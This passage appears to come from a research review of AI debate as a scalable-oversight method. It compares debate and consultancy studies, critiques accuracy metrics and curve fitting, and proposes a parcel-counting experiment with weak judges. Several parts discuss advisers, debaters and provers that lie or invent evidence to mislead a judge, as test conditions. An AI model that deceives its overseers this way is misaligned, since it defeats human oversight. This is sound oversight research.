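| Michael and colleagues | Stories of 27,700 characters | No | 2.7 rounds, about 980 quoted characters | Judge | People | 84% | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories of about 5,000 tokens | No | Up to 900 words | Experimenter | People | 88% | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Exam questions to 5,000-token stories | Only between tasks | Up to 900 words | Experimenter | Four language models | Differs by task | On hidden-text tasks |
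| Irving and colleagues | 784 pixels | No | 4 or 6 pixels | Experimenter | Small neural network | 85% or 89% | Yes |
| *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* | 36 cells | No | 4 cells | Experimenter | Small trained network | 93–94% on digits | Yes |
| Invented worlds, April 2026 | One page | No | 0 to 20 questions | Experimenter | Llama 3.3 70B | 91–100% | By a fallible model |
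| Rahman and colleagues | One claim | No | Three rounds, about 11 minutes | Experimenter | People | 70% | Sources cited |
| Carro and colleagues | One claim | No | Up to 600 words | Experimenter | People | 58% | No |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | One programming problem | No | Two rounds | Experimenter | Qwen3.5-35B | Macro-F1 of 83 | No |
| Perez and colleagues | Up to 12 sentences, or 27 and more | Two groups | 6 to 12 sentences | Experimenter | Early language model | 58%, then 50% | Yes |
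| *Debate-to-Detect* | News texts of up to 400 words | Four groups | 1 to 6 rounds | Experimenter | GPT-4o | 82% with four rounds | No |
| *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* | 256 to 67 million classifier calls | Ten sizes | 74 to 80 queries | Protocol | Program | Error below one in a trillion | Yes |

### Which rows can be compared

The first two rows are the best match. Both studies used stories from the same collection, human judges and checked quotations. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words, including the judge's messages, and the debaters in the other study wrote at most 900. But because the stories and the amounts of reading are so similar, the two rows are two measurements of the same point.

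The two image studies also aren't directly comparable, even though the judge saw four pieces of each image in both. The pieces were pixels in one study and cells in the other. A cell is a block of pixels, so four cells show much more of a digit than four pixels.

A line through all the rows would depend mostly on the choice of units. The four-pixel debates of 2018 and the story debates of Michael and colleagues were about equally accurate, and a story has 35 times as many characters as a digit has pixels. Effort seems to grow much faster than size if it is measured by the evidence revealed, which rises 245-fold from 4 pixels to 980 characters, but it seems hardly to grow if it is measured by the number of turns the debaters took, which rises from 4 to 5.4.

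The accuracy column has similar problems. In the online discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an updated account of the proposer-critic experiments, the researchers describe a judge that always agreed with the consultant. Its accuracy was 60.8%, because the consultant was right that often, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378. If both figures went in one column, they would look like results from two very different judges.

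*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) shows that plain accuracy can also be misleading. On a sample of school maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who accepted its answer without checking would have been more than 90% accurate.

One proposed measure is how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by lying. If the judge gives a truthful adviser's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying adviser's answer 0.6, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. If the judge believes every adviser equally, the score is zero, however often the advisers are right.

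Comparing conditions within a study, such as debate and consultancy on the same stories, avoids most of these problems but provides no evidence about larger tasks.

### The two experiments with several task sizes

A search found no experiment in which a weaker judge decided debates on one kind of task over a wide range of sizes. *Debate-to-Detect* comes closest among studies of debate. Its 14 agents all run on GPT-4o. Two sides argue over whether a news text is real or fake, and judges then divide seven points between them on each of five criteria, such as accuracy and the reliability of sources. In one example, the side defending the claim that strong liquor prevents COVID-19 lost 10 points to 25.

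The researchers took 50 texts from each of four length groups, half of them fake, and ran debates of one to six rounds. The F1 score was highest with four rounds for texts of up to 100 words, five for 100–200 and 200–300 words, and six for 300–400 words. They conclude that longer texts need longer debates.

The data are too thin to show how fast the need for more rounds grows with text length. With 50 texts and about 80% accuracy, the standard error is nearly six percentage points, so chance could easily determine which of the six settings scores best. Six rounds was also the maximum, so accuracy on the longest texts might have been higher still with seven. And the number of rounds at which accuracy peaks is a different quantity from the effort needed to reach a set accuracy.

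Even if the four results were exact, they would fit very different curves. If each length group is plotted at its midpoint, a straight line and a logarithm both come within half a round of every result. But for a text of 35,000 words, the line predicts about 214 rounds and the logarithm about 10.

The rewinding experiment covers a far wider range, but instead of using an opponent, it gives the verifier control over the AI system's memory. The system, called the prover, first fixes a complete record of its computation. The verifier asks about one part of the record, restores the prover to its state before the question, and then asks about another part. The prover can't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them.

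The computation is a majority vote over a classifier's labels for many partial views of a handwritten digit. The table gives results for six of the ten sizes. The times come from multiplying published ratios, except the last, which is the published figure.

| Classifier calls in the computation | Calls the verifier makes | Verifier's time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 75 | 0.52 |
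| 65,536 | 76 | 0.69 |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 0.95 |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 1.49 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 1.9 |

The number of calls stays almost constant because the votes were never close. In the typical circuit, about 31% of the classifier's answers would have had to change to flip the result. A prover that defends a false result must misreport at least that share, so each random check has at least a 31% chance of catching it. The chance that 77 checks all miss is at most 0.69^77, which is less than one in a trillion.

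With a margin of 1%, the same formula gives about 2,800 checks. The researchers had also chosen images with a comfortable margin at the smallest size. The result shows that the work of checking can stay constant when an answer is robust, but it doesn't show what happens when one error can overturn the answer. All the provers in these runs were honest, so the runs didn't test the protection against cheating, which comes from the proof.

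### Why a narrow range cannot identify the curve

Suppose a judge needs 10 units of effort for a task of size 1,000 and 11 for one of size 2,000. At least three curves pass through both points. A logarithm adds one unit each time the task size doubles, a power law multiplies effort by 1.1 with each doubling, and a straight line adds one unit for every 1,000 increase in size.

| Task size | Logarithm | Power law | Straight line |
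|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 4,000 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 26 | 1,009 |

Over a tenfold range of task sizes, the straight line is clearly different from the other two curves, but the logarithm and the power law are less than half a unit apart. Measurement error makes those two even harder to tell apart. If the true effort at size 2,000 could be anything from 10.5 to 11.5, the logarithm predicts between 15 and 25 at size one million, and the power law predicts between 16 and 40.

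All three curves have some theoretical support. The logarithm comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the straight line comes from the case where an argument contains a single error that nobody can locate. A power law follows from a result of Li and colleagues if task size is measured by the amount of evidence at the bottom of the argument. They prove that if debaters can learn what a person would say only by asking, no protocol can reliably find a flawed sub-claim in fewer than about ρ^*d* queries, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument and ρ measures its sensitivity to small errors.

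In their example, each claim rests on 99 papers, two thirds of which support it, and ρ is 4. Each additional level multiplies the evidence by 99 and the number of queries by 4, so effort grows roughly as size to the power 0.3. If every sub-claim is essential, ρ equals the number of sub-claims and effort grows in proportion to size.

A curve can fit well over a wide range of sizes and still predict larger sizes badly, as the verifier's time in the rewinding experiment shows. Over the six smallest of the ten sizes, from 256 to 262,144 calls, a logarithm fits all the times to within 8% and a power law to within 6%. For 67 million calls, the fitted logarithm predicts 1.06 milliseconds and the power law 1.26, but the verifier took 1.9.

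Part of the program's work grows with the square root of the computation's size, but in the smaller computations a fixed amount of other work hides this growth. A researcher who had stopped at 262,144 calls, after a thousandfold increase, could easily have reported logarithmic growth. Human judges also do some work that doesn't depend on the task's size, such as reading the question and learning the rules, so researchers running a debate experiment could be misled in the same way.

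### From verdicts to a fitted curve

The experimenter first has to use the judges' verdicts to measure the effort required. For each task size, the experimenter gives groups of judges different budgets and fits a rising curve to their accuracy. The curve starts at the accuracy judges reach with no evidence and levels off at the accuracy they reach with as much evidence as they want. The required effort is the budget at which the curve reaches the target accuracy, for example 85%.

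The budgets tested need to be close together around the target accuracy. In the earlier ledger example, accuracy on the largest ledger was 77% with 8 checks, 85% with 12 and 88% with 16. An experimenter who tested only 8 and 16 checks and drew a straight line between the results would have estimated that reaching 85% took nearly 14 checks instead of 12.

The next step is to fit a constant, a logarithm, a power law and a straight line to the required efforts, leaving out the two largest task sizes. The test is how well each curve predicts the effort at those two sizes. Leaving out sizes in the middle would be a much weaker test, because all the curves have to pass close to the points on either side.

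A fair comparison also needs a curve of the form *a* + *b*·*n*^*k*, which adds a fixed amount of effort to a part that grows with task size. The curve is a straight line when *k* is 1 and looks more like a logarithm as *k* approaches 0. No experiment can rule out a very small *k*, so the useful result is a range of values for *k*. Showing that *k* is below 0.05, for example, would be good evidence that effort grows slowly over the sizes people care about.

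The experimenter can measure how uncertain these estimates are by redrawing the tasks at random many times and repeating the whole calculation each time, including the step that converts accuracy into effort. Treating each required effort as exact would make the chosen curve look far more certain than it is.

### How many judgments the comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracies *p* and *q* at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 7.85 × [*p*(1 – *p*) + *q*(1 – *q*)] / (*p* – *q*)² judgments per condition. Telling 74% from 84% takes about 256 judgments per condition, and telling 80% from 85% takes about 900. Halving the difference multiplies the number by roughly four.

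Few existing studies are large enough for the finer comparison. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, for example, used 100 questions and found no significant difference between two and four turns of debate. They suggest their school maths problems may have been too simple for more turns to help, but 100 questions could also be too few to detect a modest benefit.

The formula assumes the judgments are independent. If nine people judge each of 100 tasks and their verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.1, the 900 judgments contain only as much information as 500 independent ones. When a computer generates the tasks, researchers can avoid this by using a new task for every judgment.

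With 900 independent judgments and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is 2.3 percentage points. In the largest ledger, accuracy rose by about two points per check between 8 and 12 checks, so this margin corresponds to about 1.2 checks.

### The missing experiment

A suitable task is to count the late deliveries in a file of parcel records. Each record is a sentence or two giving the date a parcel was due and the date it arrived. A computer writes the records, so the correct count is known for a file of any size. The files contain 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096, 16,384 or 65,536 records, so the largest is about 1,000 times the size of the smallest.

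The judge chooses between the correct count and a count that is off by one parcel, so the answer depends on every record and added records are not padding. The difference must stay at one parcel however large the file is. If the wrong count were always 10% too high, a judge could estimate the answer from a random sample of about the same size for every file, as in the majority votes of the rewinding experiment.

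The judge cannot see the file and has a budget of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 checks. One check means opening a record or confirming that two subtotals add up to the total above them. At every size, the experimenter tests each budget under four conditions:

- **Debate.** One debater defends a count and splits it into subtotals for the two halves of the file. The other disputes one half, and they continue in this way until they reach a single record.
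- **Consultancy.** One adviser, who is wrong half the time, gives subtotals on request, and the judge decides which to pursue.
- **Single critique.** One model writes out its verdict on every record along with all the subtotals. Another points to one alleged error, and there is no reply.
- **Random evidence.** The computer opens records at random, and nobody argues.

The single critique tests whether an exchange between debaters adds anything beyond pointing out an error. Random evidence tests whether the task depends on the records. Judges given random evidence should do well on the file of 64 records, where the largest budget covers every record, and stay near 50% on the other files. If they do better than that on the other files, something besides the records is revealing the answer.

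In the first three conditions, half the sessions use software that confirms each quoted record. In the other half, debaters and advisers can invent records, and the judge has to use a check to look up the real one. Comparing the two halves shows how much of the judge's work the software does.

The experiment also needs judges at two skill levels, such as a small and a medium-sized language model, because extra debate may help a weak judge more than a strong one, as Kenton and colleagues found with rebuttals. In *Debate-to-Detect*, using the weaker GPT-3.5 only for the judging stage lowered F1 by 6.9 points, more than using it for any other stage. *When does debate help a weak judge?* argues that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain capability level.

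In the first stage, all the debaters and advisers should have a program that gives the correct count for any part of the file, so that any failures are due to the judge or the rules. Removing the program in a second stage shows how much the debaters' counting errors add to the judge's work.

The counting experiment should also give every format the same number of attempts to find persuasive evidence, as the image study did with 1,296 per image, so that neither debate nor consultancy gains from a longer search. When the researchers in that study trained judges only to say whether the agent's claim was correct, most of the agents ended up choosing the right class no more often than chance. Judges in the counting experiment should therefore practise on files with known answers and give a probability for each of the two counts.

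Evidence checking applies to three of the four conditions, which makes seven arrangements. With six sizes, five budgets and two judges, there are 420 combinations. At 200 verdicts per combination, each curve of accuracy against budget uses 1,000 verdicts, and the first stage needs 84,000. That total is realistic for model judges, since Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 model verdicts.

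The full design would be far too expensive to run with human judges, but they could judge debates and consultancies at three of the sizes with one budget. With 256 verdicts for each combination, this comes to 1,536 verdicts, or about 280 hours if each takes 11 minutes, as in the study by Rahman and colleagues.

### Results that would count for and against logarithmic growth

In the debate condition, the rules make the number of halvings grow logarithmically with file size, from 6 for the smallest file to 16 for the largest. The experiment tests whether judges reach 85% accuracy with roughly that many checks, because counting rounds would only reflect the rules.

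If everyone plays perfectly, the judge needs one check per halving and one for the final record, which comes to 7, 9, 11 and 13 checks for the four smallest files. A logarithm fitted to these numbers predicts 15 and 17 for the two largest, a power law predicts 16 and 20, and a straight line predicts 28 and 89. With a margin of error of about one check, an experimenter could tell 17 from 20 at the largest size, but not 15 from 16 at the next largest. The predictions also have errors, so the experimenter should collect more judgments on the largest files than on the rest.

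Real judges will probably need more checks than this minimum. The evidence would favour logarithmic growth if the number of checks still rose by about the same amount with every doubling and a logarithmic curve best predicted the results for the two largest files. The result should hold for both judges, although the weaker one may need more checks at every size. Consultancy should do much worse as the files grow, because no opponent points out the false subtotal and the judge has to guess which half to pursue. The chance of reaching the false record is 1 in 64 for the smallest file and 1 in 65,536 for the largest. If consultancy needed as few checks as debate, the slow growth would have some other cause, such as a careless adviser.

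Growth that speeds up in the two largest files would count against the theory's usefulness in practice, as would accuracy that stays below 85% on large files at every budget. The second stage could easily produce such a result, because a small, constant error rate is enough to turn logarithmic growth into something close to a power law. Suppose that without the counting program, the honest debater picks the correct half only 90% of the time. It would then get every choice right 53% of the time with 6 halvings and 19% of the time with 16. If the judge repeats the debate until the error is found, the average number of checks rises from about 13 for the smallest file to 92 for the largest, compared with 7 and 17 for perfect debaters.

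In the single-critique condition, the number of checks should stay flat, and only the reference to the alleged error should get longer, from 6 bits to 16. But the number of checks could also appear flat because the judge accepts whatever the critic says. To test for this, some of the critics should allege errors in correct records. Only a judge who checks the records will reject those objections.

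If judge effort grows logarithmically only when software confirms the quotations, the result would still be useful wherever software can do this, as with documents and databases. It would be much less informative about debates over evidence that no program can look up, such as what a witness saw.
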